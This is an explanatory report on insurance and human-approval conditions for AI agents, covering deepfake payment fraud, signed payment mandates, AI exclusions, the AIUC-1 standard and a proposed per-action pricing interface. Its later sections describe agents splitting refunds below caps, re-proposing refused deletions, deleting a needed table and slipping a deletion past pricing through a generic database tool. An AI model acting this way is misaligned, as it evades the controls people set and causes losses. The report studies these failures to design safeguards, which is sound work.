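Deepfakes, realistic AI-generated imitations of people, make it easier to trick someone into sincerely approving a payment. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a confidential transaction that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer. The employee was suspicious at first, but then joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the officer and other colleagues. Hong Kong police said everyone else on the call was fake. The employee made 15 transfers totalling about HK$200 million, or roughly $25 million.

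The call gave the employee no independent confirmation because the criminals had arranged it. Calling the chief financial officer on a number from the company's directory would have been a better test. Under wording like Intact's, an insurer could argue that the criminals' video call was neither a pre-arranged callback nor an established procedure. A looser condition, requiring only that the employee "confirm the payment with a senior manager," would leave room for dispute over whether talking to a convincing fake counts as confirmation.

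A firm that followed the right procedure might still have limited cover. According to Ward and Smith, some endorsements exclude losses from voice deepfakes or manipulated video. Arup's loss was also about 100 times the highest common policy limit.

An approval gate would not have stopped the Arup payments if the employee had been the approver. The log would have accurately recorded an authorised person's approval of each one. To reduce such losses, a condition has to control where the approver gets information. For a payment to a new account, it could require the approver to contact the payee, and anyone inside the company who ordered the payment, using contact details the firm held before the request arrived. A second approver helps only if that person makes a separate check, as Star Title's loss illustrates.

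### What a signed payment mandate adds

A signed payment mandate is a digital record of what a user authorised an AI agent to buy. The merchant and payment firms check it before the purchase goes through, and it is harder to alter than the retailer's own approval log. Google developed a system of such mandates called the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2).

Suppose the retailer's agent wants to buy 40 office chairs for $8,000 while the finance manager is available. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go roughly as follows:

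1. The merchant signs a checkout that lists the chairs and the price, and sends it to the agent.
2. The agent prepares a Checkout Mandate, which authorises it to buy those items, and a Payment Mandate, which authorises it to pay for them.
3. A "trusted surface" shows the manager the purchase and obtains a signature on both mandates. It must be conventional software, without a language model that might misdescribe the purchase.
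4. The firm that provides the payment credentials checks the Payment Mandate and releases a credential for this purchase.
5. The merchant checks the Checkout Mandate and takes the payment. The agent receives signed receipts for the checkout and the payment.

Both mandates contain a *hash* of the checkout, a short code calculated from its contents. If someone later raised the price to $9,000, the hash would no longer match the checkout.

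When the manager is absent, the signature covers a set of limits instead of a particular purchase. The manager might authorise the agent to buy up to 40 chairs before Friday at no more than $200 each. The agent later chooses a checkout and signs the final mandates with its own digital key, which the manager's mandate identifies. The merchant and payment firms then check that the purchase falls within the limits.

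An insurance policy would need to specify whether limits signed in advance count as approval. If the policy requires a person to approve "each purchase," limits signed on Monday may not satisfy it when the agent buys chairs on Thursday. If signed limits are enough, the insurer accepts that nobody will check the seller or the quality of the chairs unless the limits cover them.

AP2 has a rule meant to stop an agent from using one set of limits for several purchases. The agent must not present another mandate under the same limits unless it has received a rejection for the previous one. But the agent itself has to follow this rule, and the specification elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker. A payment firm would do well to keep its own record of which mandates an agent has used.

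In a dispute, the parties can check the signatures, recalculate the hashes and match the mandates to the receipts. If everything agrees, the retailer will find it hard to deny that the agent had authority for the purchase. But the strength of this evidence depends on who signed the mandates, because AP2 also accepts signatures from trusted agent providers. In that case, it depends on whether the provider accurately recorded the user's decision.

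Even the manager's own signature does not prove that the manager read the screen or that no criminal had deceived them. The Arup employee, who believed the payments were genuine, would probably have signed a mandate for each one. Signatures might have helped The Children's Place more. If the real supplier had signed its bank details with a key that the retailer already knew, the hacker could not have changed them without invalidating the signature. The known key would have served the same purpose as the predetermined phone number. AP2 deals with purchases from merchants, though, so it would need changes to handle supplier forms or the retailer's refunds.

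AP2's first version supported purchases with the user present. Nawrocki (2026) reports in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that in April 2026 Google added support for purchases without the user present and gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the Alliance group that is turning AP2 into a payment standard.

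AP2 does not yet specify how long anyone must keep the mandates, how to retrieve them after a loss, or how to use them in a dispute. EMVCo, the technical body for card payments, has proposed a service that could fill part of this gap. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the service would let payment firms retrieve, before, during and after a transaction, what a consumer had authorised. The proposal was still a draft in October 2026, so an insurer that wants to rely on mandates should require the policyholder to keep them.

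## The cover now sold for AI agents and what it asks about human oversight

Payment-fraud insurers wrote their call-back conditions for employees, and few older policies mention AI agents. Many insurers are now excluding AI from those policies, while a few sell affirmative AI cover, which expressly covers losses that AI causes. An approval condition fits best in affirmative cover, because a policy that excludes AI would not cover the loss even if a manager had approved the agent's action.

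### Older policies that do not mention AI

Many firms already have some insurance for their agents without having asked for it. Insurers call this silent cover, because the policy's general terms cover a loss without mentioning AI. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in such policies.

The law firm Jones Day (2026) suggests that a cyber or property policy might pay if, for example, a logistics platform failed and disrupted a supply chain. Fenwick, another law firm, notes that cyber policies could also cover data breaches involving AI. If our retailer's agent emailed the customer list to the wrong supplier, a cyber policy might therefore cover the leak much as it would an employee's mistake. Without an approval term, the insurer could not refuse the claim just because no manager had read the email.

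Silent cover is less reliable than this suggests. The insurer has not priced the risk, so it has more reason to dispute a large claim. Wording meant for employees may also fit an agent badly, as it does in some payment-fraud policies.

Underwriters may not realise how much of this risk they hold. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a Deloitte survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. The surveys had different questions and respondents, so the gap between their results is only suggestive.

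### The exclusions of 2026

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office introduced endorsements that exclude generative AI from commercial general liability policies, which cover a firm's liability for harm to others. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from Big I, a US association of insurance agents, describes the broadest endorsement, CG 40 47, as optional. CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation.

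Two narrower generative AI exclusions from the Insurance Services Office are each a page long. *Exclusion* (2025), numbered CG 40 48, removes only cover for personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. *Exclusion* (2025), numbered CG 35 08, removes bodily injury and property damage from separate cover for a firm's products and completed work. Both define generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses, including text and code. An agent built on a language model would almost certainly meet this definition. Trout and colleagues object that the definition groups such agents with simpler systems that return text and wait for the next request.

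Neither form makes an exception for work that a person has reviewed. Suppose the retailer's agent drafts an email to its suppliers that wrongly accuses a former supplier of fraud. A manager reads and approves the draft, and the former supplier sues for defamation. Under CG 40 48, the insurer could refuse the claim despite the approval. The retailer might argue that the harm arose from the manager's decision to send the email, but American courts tend to read "arising out of" broadly and would probably find the harm closely enough connected to the AI draft. The retailer would have a better argument if the agent's draft had been harmless and the manager had added the accusation.

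These forms matter less for refunds, because general liability insurance would not normally pay for money the retailer lost to a fraudster. Other exclusions apply to a wider range of policies. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own forms, according to Trout and colleagues, and US regulators have approved over 80% of such filings. Berkley's, which lawyers call an absolute exclusion, applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. The *Policyholder Playbook* from Haynes Boone, a law firm that acts for policyholders, quotes a similar exclusion from an actual policy, which applies to claims "in any way involving" the policyholder's use of generative AI. With wording that broad, the insurer would need to show only that the policyholder used AI, so a manager's careful review would not help the policyholder.

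A specialist quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) says the January forms set off a boom in AI exclusions. These exclusions can cause problems for a business even before it has a claim. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns builders that a gap in cover may put them in breach of a contract or disqualify them from bidding for work.

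Haynes Boone points out that exclusions are negotiable. The retailer could ask its insurer to add that the exclusion does not apply to actions a named manager approved beforehand. That sentence would turn a general exclusion into an approval condition and give the retailer a reason to install an approval gate, which the standard exclusions do not.

### Policies that expressly cover AI

Fenwick reports that insurers are trying to define the limits of AI cover, sometimes by granting it expressly but more often by excluding it. These exclusions may create demand for policies that expressly cover AI. The head of AI insurance at Munich Re, a large reinsurer, expects firms to buy back the cover their older policies no longer include.

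Insurers usually sell affirmative cover in one of two forms, according to Trout and colleagues. The first is an endorsement to an existing policy, such as a cyber policy, often with a lower limit for AI losses. The second is a separate policy for failures such as hallucinations (false statements that a model generates), data leaks and copyright infringement. Limits on these separate policies reach $50 million, which would be ample for our retailer, but the largest deployments will need 10 to 100 times as much. These policies are also expensive, hard to obtain and often narrow.

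Sellers of this cover include Armilla, Testudo, and Munich Re and its subsidiary HSB. A buyer should read the policy and the application form before relying on the cover. A brochure that advertises cover for hallucinations does not show whether the policy pays for an unauthorised refund, or whether the insurer can refuse the claim because nobody approved the refund. The buyer's answers on the application form also matter, as cyber policyholders have learned.

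### What the AIUC-1 standard says about approval

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) publishes a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1 and links certification to insurance. AgentCertified, a website about such certificates, says the voice-AI company ElevenLabs became the first policyholder with AIUC-1 backing in February 2026. In August, Stan (2026) reported in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* that Lovable was the first coding-agent platform to obtain the certificate, which comes with underwriting from Lloyd's. Neither report gives the policy terms, so neither shows whether a missing human approval would affect a claim.

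The standard is public. AIUC sent its *Response to Consultation* and the standard's 15 July 2026 release to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. For each requirement, the standard lists what a firm "should" do and what it "may" do.

| Requirement | What a firm should do | What it may also do |
|---|---|---|
| D003, unsafe tool calls | Allow only approved functions, cap transactions and log every call | Require a person to approve sensitive operations |
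| C005, high-risk outputs specific to the agent | Detect and block them, or flag them for review | Define when a person must review them and who handles difficult cases |
| C007, flagging high-risk outputs (optional) | Define and detect the outputs that need review | Assign reviewers and record their decisions |
| C009, intervention (optional) | Let users pause, stop or redirect the system | Review the record of interventions regularly |
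| E015, logs | Record inputs, processing steps and outputs | Record human approvals and make tampering evident |
| E004, changes to the system | Name a person who must approve changes to the model, its main instructions or its safeguards | Use digital signatures to verify approved software |

AIUC-1 therefore does not require a person to approve an agent's actions. AIUC's response gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The firm's evidence that it had controlled this risk would be its tool settings, transaction limits and logs, and would include human approval only if the firm had chosen that control. The retailer could presumably obtain a certificate by capping refunds at $2,000, even if nobody reviewed the refunds.

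That may be a sensible choice. A cap works at any hour and does not depend on a reviewer staying alert, and a retailer that never needs to make large refunds loses little by having one. But an insurer that wants a person to approve refunds would have to do more than require the certificate. It would have to name the optional controls in the policy, including the one for logging approvals.

The standard does call for human approval of changes to the system. If the approval gate counts as a safeguard, a named person would have to approve its removal, which could stop a busy employee from switching it off. In its response, AIUC also says that changes to transaction authority or approval thresholds should prompt a new assessment. An insurer could likewise require the retailer to report any plan to raise its threshold from $10,000 to $50,000.

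### Who checks, and what the certificate covers

Outside auditors accredited by AIUC check that the firm has the controls. AIUC runs technical tests, then reviews all the material and issues the certificate. The standard calls for tests of tool calls at least every three months, including attempts to make the agent take unauthorised actions. A quarterly test would be much more likely than a yearly form to reveal a refund route that bypasses the gate, provided the testers try that route.

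AIUC thus writes the standard, tests firms against it and decides who passes. It acknowledges that it has a commercial interest in outside assurance. Zeltser argues in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that a new certificate has to earn credibility through repeated scrutiny and that this one is only beginning to. A partnership with the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, may bring more such scrutiny. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the two organisations launched a joint certification in October. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents.

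A certificate may also cover the wrong system. AIUC itself says that a provider's certificate does not show that a particular customer has configured the product properly. If our retailer used a certified voice agent to handle refund calls, an insurer could not learn from the certificate whether the retailer had set a threshold or who answered the approval requests. The insurer would need an assessment of the retailer's own set-up.

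### When a certificate lapses

Trout and colleagues suggest that falling out of compliance with a standard could give an insurer contractual grounds to refuse a claim. They compare this to cyber policies, where disputes can arise if a policyholder has let a security certificate lapse or misrepresented it.

Suppose the retailer warrants that it will keep its agent certified throughout the policy period. The certificate expires on 1 June, the agent refunds $50,000 to a fraudster on 10 June, and AIUC renews the certificate on 20 June. Under the UK's Insurance Act 2015, the breach would suspend cover from 1 to 20 June, so the insurer could refuse the claim unless the retailer could rely on section 11.

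The retailer would argue that the expiry could not have increased the risk, because its software was the same on 10 June as on 31 May. That argument might fail if the court followed *MOK Petro* and considered the term as a whole, because certification involves regular attempts to make the agent misbehave, which could reduce the risk of a fraudulent refund. The retailer might then lose its claim even if a manager had carefully checked and approved this refund. In the United States, an expired certificate could have the same effect as the yacht's expired tags in *Raiders Retreat* if the wording were comparable.

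Conversely, if an employee switches off the approval gate while the certificate is valid, the retailer has still kept its promise to stay certified, so the insurer would need a separate term to refuse a claim for an unapproved refund. A certification condition is easy to monitor because the certificate has an expiry date, but it gives the insurer little control over whether anyone reviews refunds.

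The condition should also specify a version of the standard. AIUC revises AIUC-1 every quarter, so a one-year policy could span four releases. If the policy required compliance with the "current" standard, a new requirement could put the retailer in breach a few weeks after AIUC published it. A fixed version or a grace period would avoid this. If the agent's supplier holds the certificate, the retailer cannot renew it, so the policy could require the retailer only to report a lapse promptly after learning of it.

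### What insurers could ask and test

Trout and colleagues propose that underwriters ask whether the agent recommends actions or carries them out, and how much human oversight it has. Underwriters would also ask who manages AI risk in the firm, what powers those people have and how well they understand the system.

The paper recommends asking how and when the agent hands decisions to a person, and ideally requesting the firm's *override rate*, which is how often people reverse or change what the agent proposes. If the retailer's manager reviewed 200 refunds last month and refused six, the override rate was 3%. This is more informative than a "yes" on a form, but a rate of zero could mean either that the agent made no mistakes or that the manager approved everything without reading it. An insurer that rewarded high rates would encourage managers to refuse valid refunds. It would do better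 to check a sample of the decisions against the original orders.

Insurers would also require regular tests. Some would measure how often the agent fails under normal conditions, and others would try to make it fail. The paper notes that a system may refuse a bad request at first but give in by the tenth attempt, and that a process for passing cases to a person may work in isolation but fail under prolonged manipulation. A tester could spend an hour posing as a persistent customer to see whether the agent splits a $12,000 refund into two payments, each below the threshold.

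Such tests could partly make up for the shortage of claims data. If the agent proposed four fraudulent refunds in 1,000 realistic trials, the insurer would have a rough failure rate before anyone had made a claim. But that rate would not measure how many of the four the manager would stop, so the insurer would have to test the agent and the manager together to estimate the benefit of an approval condition.

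Firms with better safeguards would pay less. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security and that nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% after engineering reviews. Insurers could likewise offer a discount for a tested approval gate.

Trout and several co-authors work for AIUC, which would benefit if insurers adopted these proposals. Other co-authors work for insurers, brokers and AI developers. The paper discloses AIUC's interest where it compares AIUC-1 with three other standards, and says all four were judged on the same points to limit the conflict. It also acknowledges that AIUC-1 is more burdensome than some alternatives and changes often.

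### Monitoring agents while they work

According to the paper, monitoring is likely to develop in two stages. At first, insurers would rely on frequent audits and give policyholders time to fix problems before a second round. Later, they would get data from AI developers and cloud companies, leaving policyholders with much less work. The data could include which model a firm uses, whether it has switched off a content filter and how often its agent takes high-impact actions such as payments.

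This would help an insurer notice a change in risk. For example, a retailer might say its agent only answers questions about deliveries, while the data show it now issues 300 refunds a week. The data would be less useful for checking approvals. The AI developer can see that the model requested a refund but may not know whether a manager approved it, because the approval gate is in the retailer's own systems.

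Trout and colleagues offer weak evidence from cyber insurance that active supervision reduces losses. They report that the 25% of large US cyber insurers with the lowest loss ratios consistently did more than 20% better than the market, and that the gap between the best and worst 25% widened in 2020 as ransomware spread. But the best 25% of any ranking will beat the average even if only luck separates the insurers, and a few large claims could also have widened the gap in 2020.

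A survey of German businesses is more informative. Losses among insured firms rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by about 250%. Insurers' supervision may have contributed to the difference, but the insured firms may also have been more careful before they bought cover.

Some firms offer to block agents' actions as well as monitor them. AIUC-1's optional safeguards include a version of this, which checks each tool call against a policy before the call runs. An insurer or its contractor could use such a check to hold any large refund that lacked a recorded approval. The retailer would then avoid the loss, instead of learning after the fraud that it had no cover.

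Blocking also carries risks. If the outside service failed, the retailer would have to stop all large refunds or let them through unchecked. If the service wrongly blocked an urgent $40,000 order for stock, the retailer might blame the insurer for lost sales. If it let an unapproved refund through, the retailer might argue that the insurer had waived the condition. The insurer and retailer should agree in the contract what happens in each case before the insurer gains any power to intervene.

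### Disputes over what caused a loss

Insurers have few past claims to guide them, and those they have may soon be out of date. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, while claims data can take a year or more to influence prices. Public databases of AI incidents rarely record what each incident cost. An insurer deciding which actions need approval therefore has to rely heavily on tests and judgement.

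Limited data also makes insurers fear a single fault that affects many customers at once. Three AI developers supply over 80% of deployments, so a defect in one model could produce thousands of claims. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures of the underlying model, including hallucinations. They accept that, without good logs, it is often impossible to tell such a failure from a customer's mistake in setting up the agent.

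This exclusion could let an insurer refuse a claim even when the insured has met an approval condition. Suppose the retailer's agent invents a rule that customers may return goods after five years, and proposes a $50,000 refund. The policy requires a person to approve the refund, and the manager does so by mistake. The insurer could still refuse the claim by arguing that the model hallucinated the rule. The retailer would want to show that its instructions to the agent were badly written, because the policy might cover that mistake. If the hallucination and the instructions both contributed to the loss, the English rule on combined causes would probably favour the insurer.

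An investigator might try to settle the dispute by running the same request through the model without the retailer's instructions, then checking the documents the agent had retrieved. This would not always give a clear answer, because a model can produce different outputs from the same request. In its response, AIUC also warns against relying on the reasoning a model displays, because that reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. AIUC recommends keeping records of what the agent received, which tools it used, what people approved and what happened next.

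An insurer that wants approvals to matter should limit the exclusion. It could exclude a widespread model failure that affects many policyholders, but still cover an isolated error that the retailer's manager missed despite doing the required review. Otherwise the retailer could pay someone to check every large refund and have no cover for the mistakes that person was most likely to face.

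## A proposed contract that prices each agent action before it runs

Insurers usually set one price for a whole policy period. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) proposes pricing each of an AI agent's actions just before it runs. Hao-Hsuan Chen, who works on risk management and insurance at National Chengchi University in Taiwan, calls the proposed software the Actuarial Action Interface. It compares an action with a safe default, such as saving a draft, and estimates how much more the firm could lose by going ahead. That estimate is the price. The action runs if the price fits within what remains of the agent's reserve, a fixed allowance for possible losses. Otherwise the safe default runs, and for some actions that default is to ask a person.

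### Seven classes of action

The interface first sorts the action into one of seven classes. It does this from the tool's specification, which should state, for example, whether the tool moves money, and not from the model's own account of the action. It applies the tests below in order and stops at the first that fits.

| Order | Test | Class | Safe default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does it bind an outsider? | External commitment | Escalate to a designated person and pause the agent |
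| 2 | Does it move more money than the cap? | Large payment | Draft it for human approval |
| 3 | Does it move money, up to the cap? | Small payment | The action itself |
| 4 | Does it overwrite or remove data in a way that nobody can undo? | Destructive action | Log the proposal without carrying it out |
| 5 | Does it overwrite or remove data in a way that someone can undo? | Modification | Work out and record the changes without applying them |
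| 6 | Does it only add data? | Addition | The action itself |
| 7 | Does it only read data? | Read-only action | The action itself |

The contract sets the cap as a sum of money. Small payments, additions and read-only actions already count as safe, so they cost nothing and run immediately.

Commitments to outsiders come first because the firm cannot cancel them on its own. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of a supplier that acts on an offer before the agent withdraws it. The withdrawal does not undo what the supplier has done. Chen therefore treats a payment that also binds a vendor as an external commitment, whatever its size.

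These tests are clearer than a phrase like "appropriate human oversight," but they still leave room for dispute. Chen's table lists booking a flight as a large payment, while a later passage calls it an external commitment. The table also lists sending an email to a customer as an external commitment, so a routine delivery notice would be in the same class as an order for $40,000 of stock. An insurer that wrote these classes into a policy would need tighter definitions.

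### Three actions under a $1,000 cap

Suppose our retailer's contract sets the cap at $1,000, and its agent proposes three actions:

- **A $5,000 refund.** It creates no new obligation for an outsider, but it moves more money than the cap allows, so it is a large payment. Its safe default is a draft for a manager to approve.
- **Deleting a database table of old orders.** This binds no outsider and moves no money, but it removes existing data. Chen treats deleting a table as irreversible, so this is a destructive action. Its safe default is a log entry describing the proposed deletion, and the table stays where it is.
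- **An email committing the retailer to buy $800 of packaging from a supplier.** The amount is below the cap, but the email binds an outsider, and that test comes first. Its safe default is to pass the request to a designated person and pause the agent.

The class settles only what the safe default is. Whether the original action runs depends on its price.

### How the price and the reserve decide

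Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, defines the price as the difference between two risks:

price = *ρ*(loss if the action runs) − *ρ*(loss if the safe default runs)

Here *ρ* is a measure of risk that gives bad outcomes more weight than a simple average. For a single step, Chen's main version is *ρ*(*L*) = (1/*γ*) ln E[exp(*γL*)], where E is the average over possible outcomes. A larger *γ* makes the measure more cautious. If the result is negative, the interface charges nothing.

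Suppose the $5,000 refund has a 10% chance of going to a fraudster, and drafting it for a manager would cut this to 1%. The average loss would fall by $450, from $500 to $50. With *γ* = 0.0005, the risk is about $1,501 if the agent issues the refund and $212 if it only drafts it, so the price is the difference, $1,289. The interface then adds a margin for errors in its estimate, which might bring the price to $1,500.

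The contract fixes the safe default in advance so that the retailer cannot see the price and then reduce the difference by choosing a riskier default.

Now suppose the retailer has a reserve of $4,000. The other prices in this table are also invented.

| Proposed action | Price | Reserve before | What happens | Reserve after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 refund | $1,500 | $4,000 | The refund goes out | $2,500 |
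| Deleting the table | $6,400 | $2,500 | The interface logs the proposal | $2,500 |
| Email to the supplier | $400 | $2,500 | The email goes out | $2,100 |
| Second $5,000 refund | $1,500 | $2,100 | The refund goes out | $600 |
| Third $5,000 refund | $1,500 | $600 | A manager receives a draft | $600 |

A person reviews only the third refund, although all three are the same size. Chen's scheme is therefore closer to a spending limit than to an approval condition. An insurer that wanted a person to check every refund above $1,000 would have to require the check regardless of the reserve. That requirement makes sense only if the reviews save more than they cost.

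When the reserve covers an action's price, the interface deducts that price and issues a token, a signed permission for that action alone. The agent has no passwords for the payment system or the database, so without a token it can only propose actions. The token becomes invalid if the relevant data change after the interface sets the price, for instance because another agent refunds the order.

The interface does not return the $1,500 if the first refund turns out to be genuine. Chen accepts this in exchange for a guarantee that total losses have, say, a 95% chance of staying within the total reserved. The interface divides the remaining 5% chance among the agent's actions, so with 100 actions, each price must cover its action's loss with a probability of at least 99.95%.

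### Ways a policyholder could lower the price

The cap must not rise with the reserve, so Chen has the contract state a cap that does not depend on it. If the cap were 10% of the reserve, a retailer with a $50,000 reserve would have a $5,000 cap. A $5,000 refund would then count as a small payment, and the agent could issue one after another without review and without using up any reserve.

An agent could still split a large payment into small ones. In one of Chen's tests, a $500 refund had a price of 675, which exceeded the reserve of 500. Ten $50 coupons gave away the same amount, but each was below the cap, so all ten went out at no cost.

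Chen solves this by adding up payments to the same customer over a rolling period. Once the total, *E*, passes $50, the charge is 1.5 × (*E* − 50). Each new payment incurs only what it adds to this charge, so the total charge is the same however the agent divides the money. Ten coupons now incur a charge of 1.5 × 450 = 675, the same as the refund.

This does not fully solve the problem. The first coupon is free and each later one costs 75, so seven coupons, worth $350, would still fit within the reserve of 500. The interface therefore prices the whole group before it releases any of them. This would presumably be difficult if a fraudster asked for one coupon a day, because the later requests would not have arrived yet. A fraudster with ten customer accounts could also get ten free coupons, because the running total covers only one customer.

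A retailer might also spread payments across several agents or sessions. Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, considers $1,000 of refunds split into ten sessions of $100. If each session has its own $100 allowance, the charge is zero. If the contract instead adds up everything under the retailer's control and charges 50%, the charge is $500. This works only if the insurer knows about every session.

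Unreliable software could also look safe, because an action does not run if the interface can't read the agent's request, and a careless contract would count this as a loss avoided. The model Kimi-K2.5 produced invalid requests about 36% of the time in one of Chen's refund tests. Chen's remedy is to price an ambiguous request at its most expensive plausible meaning and charge a fee for passing it to a person.

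Finally, a retailer might declare a more reliable model than the one it uses. If this saves $200 and the insurer has a 30% chance of detecting it, the penalty must be at least $667 ($200 ÷ 0.3) to remove the incentive. No penalty is large enough if the insurer can never detect the substitution. Cyber insurers have a similar problem with application forms that they check only after a claim.

### Replaying a decision after a claim

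Chen designed the interface so that the same inputs always produce the same decision. The language model proposes actions but does not classify or price them. The software does not read the clock, and it derives the random numbers for its simulations from recorded data, so a second run uses the same numbers.

An insurer's claims adjuster could use this to check a past decision:

1. The adjuster obtains the agent's original proposals, a copy of the relevant data as they stood at the start, and the contract and software versions then in force.
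2. The adjuster runs the proposals through the interface again.
3. The adjuster compares the class, price, remaining reserve and decision at each step with the original log.

Suppose the log shows that a $50,000 refund went out on 10 June, but the second run produces a draft for approval. The adjuster has the wrong inputs, the software malfunctioned, or someone tampered with the software or the log. If the two runs agree, the insurer will find it hard to argue that the interface misapplied its rules. An ordinary approval log shows what happened, but an adjuster cannot tell from it alone whether the rules were applied correctly.

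Replay does not show that the price was sensible, and it requires good records. The permanent log in Chen's design contains hashes of the proposals, which can confirm whether a document is the original but cannot recreate it. The firm may delete or redact the detailed operational record, so an insurer would need to require the retailer to keep the proposals and data long enough to settle a claim. Chen had tested the components separately but had not yet built the full test to rerun whole sets of decisions and compare the logs.

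### What happened as the reserve grew

Chen tested the interface in four environments and measured the share of authority it released at each level of reserve. That share is roughly the proportion of the agents' proposed actions with side effects that ran, and in most environments riskier and larger actions counted for more. The database environment replayed 360 sets of proposals from three models. The refund environment simulated five customer-service scenarios. The other two each used 30 public records of an agent at work, one handling retail orders and the other airline bookings.

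| Environment | Reserve to release 50% | Reserve to release 75% | Reserve to release 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund simulation | 289 | 651 | 867 |
| Retail records | 576 | 876 | 1,079 |
| Airline records | 1,014 | 2,150 | Not reached |
| Database | 6,457 | Not reached | Not reached |

The reserve needed to release half the authority therefore varied 22-fold, from 289 to 6,457. Chen writes in one passage that the database never reached 50% within the range tested, but the same passage gives a maximum of 55%, so the figure in the table is probably right. Chen attributes the order to how hard the worst actions are to reverse. A flight booking involves another company, and a deleted table is gone unless someone has a backup.

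The refund simulation is the best evidence that pricing can beat a simple limit. Its losses include the cost of wrongly refusing genuine customers, so blocking everything would not score well. With no control, the average loss was $302. A fixed limit on each action released 75% of authority and lowered the loss to $287, while the interface with a reserve of 700 released 77% and lowered it to $147. But Chen wrote the five scenarios and chose the losses, so a real shop might see a much smaller improvement.

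Losses can also rise abruptly as the reserve grows. In the database environment, the interface allowed no destructive actions with reserves up to 6,250. When the reserve was 4% higher, at 6,500, agents carried out a destructive action in 53% of runs, and the average loss roughly quadrupled, from $227 to $947.

### A live test with three models

Chen also connected three models to a working Postgres database through the interface. The agent had to retire a table that looked unused but was still needed in one task, and clean up rows marked as out of date in the other. Chen ran each combination of model, task and settings five times, for 150 runs in total.

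With a reserve of 500, the interface prevented the whole loss, $1,350 for the table and $700 for the rows, in all 30 runs. In one of these runs a call to the model failed, but Chen kept the run in the results. The results show that the software worked as intended, but they give little evidence about whether the prices were right. Deleting the table was priced at about 6,359, so a reserve of 500 was bound to stop it.

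With a reserve of 6,500, the interface would have allowed the deletion. The two OpenAI models deleted the table in all five runs, while DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted it in only two because it did not propose the deletion in the other three. An insurer might therefore reasonably charge different premiums for different models, even under the same contract.

The models often tried again after a refusal. The table shows the average number of further priced proposals each model made per run when the reserve was 500.

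| Model | Retiring the table | Cleaning up rows |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-mini | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 1.0 | 2.4 |

The order reverses between the tasks, and each figure comes from only five runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Repeated attempts would still matter for human approval, because a manager who refused a deletion might soon get a similar request and approve it by mistake. When Chen set the interface to send refused deletions to a person, it generated 1.8 to 3.0 requests per run on the table task, depending on the model. An approval condition could require the gate to show earlier refusals alongside each new request.

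Chen reports no decisions by human reviewers, so the experiments test when the interface would request approval but not whether requesting it would reduce losses.

### Whether an insurer could rely on the prices

The interface can sort actions correctly only if it has accurate information about each tool's effects. The Model Context Protocol (2026) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and its maintainers warn that a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway. They call the labels hints, and many servers provide none. The standard labels cover only whether a tool changes things, whether the change is destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with outside systems. No standard label covers whether a tool moves money, so someone would have to supply that information for every tool the retailer's agent uses.

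Honest developers can also describe their tools badly. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used language models to compare 19,200 tool descriptions with the underlying code and found that 9.93% did not match. Most mismatches concerned what the tool could do, and the description often exaggerated it, so hidden side effects were rarer than this figure suggests. But even one wrongly described tool could cause a large loss if the agent used it to delete data.

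General-purpose tools are particularly hard to classify. In one of Chen's tests, an agent sent a command to delete a table through a tool that accepts any database command. The interface priced the command at 230, as an ordinary external commitment, instead of the correct 1,000, so the command ran within a reserve of 500. Chen fixed this by having the software read the command itself before pricing it, but the fix covers only the command patterns in the test. The interface also doesn't protect against someone who steals a password or finds a way to bypass the interface.

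*When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) points out that even an accurate label marking an action as destructive protects users only if the application running the agent responds to it by asking for confirmation. Chen's interface would add that step.

The loss figures are a more serious problem. Chen chose the losses in the refund simulation, and the reserve figures depend on the loss assumptions in each environment, so the 22-fold spread does not show what insurers should charge. Insurers have too few past claims to replace these assumptions. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* also points out that the same action can be harmless for one customer and ruinous for another. The incident data and tests that Trout and colleagues recommend would help, but an insurer would still have to adjust the results for each customer.

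Chen's guarantee holds only if each price covers its loss with the promised probability, so it fails if the loss estimates are too low. High prices provide some protection. In one comparison, the average price was about 7,131, roughly five times the $1,350 loss from a destructive action. But that loss figure is invented, and a price five times as high may still be too low for a real loss. If the price is too high, the agent will refuse or escalate useful work.

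Chen does not claim that charging for actions always makes agents safer. An agent may stop because it has no safer way to do its task, or it may switch to actions that lead to worse losses later. The mathematical guarantee limits how much risk the interface releases, according to the interface's own estimates, but does not establish that the firm is better off.

None of Chen's three papers shows an insurer using the interface or paying a claim under it. Chen lists a trial with a deployed agent as future work. A useful trial would compare actual losses with the prices and track what managers did with the drafts they received.

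## Working out when a human review is worth its cost

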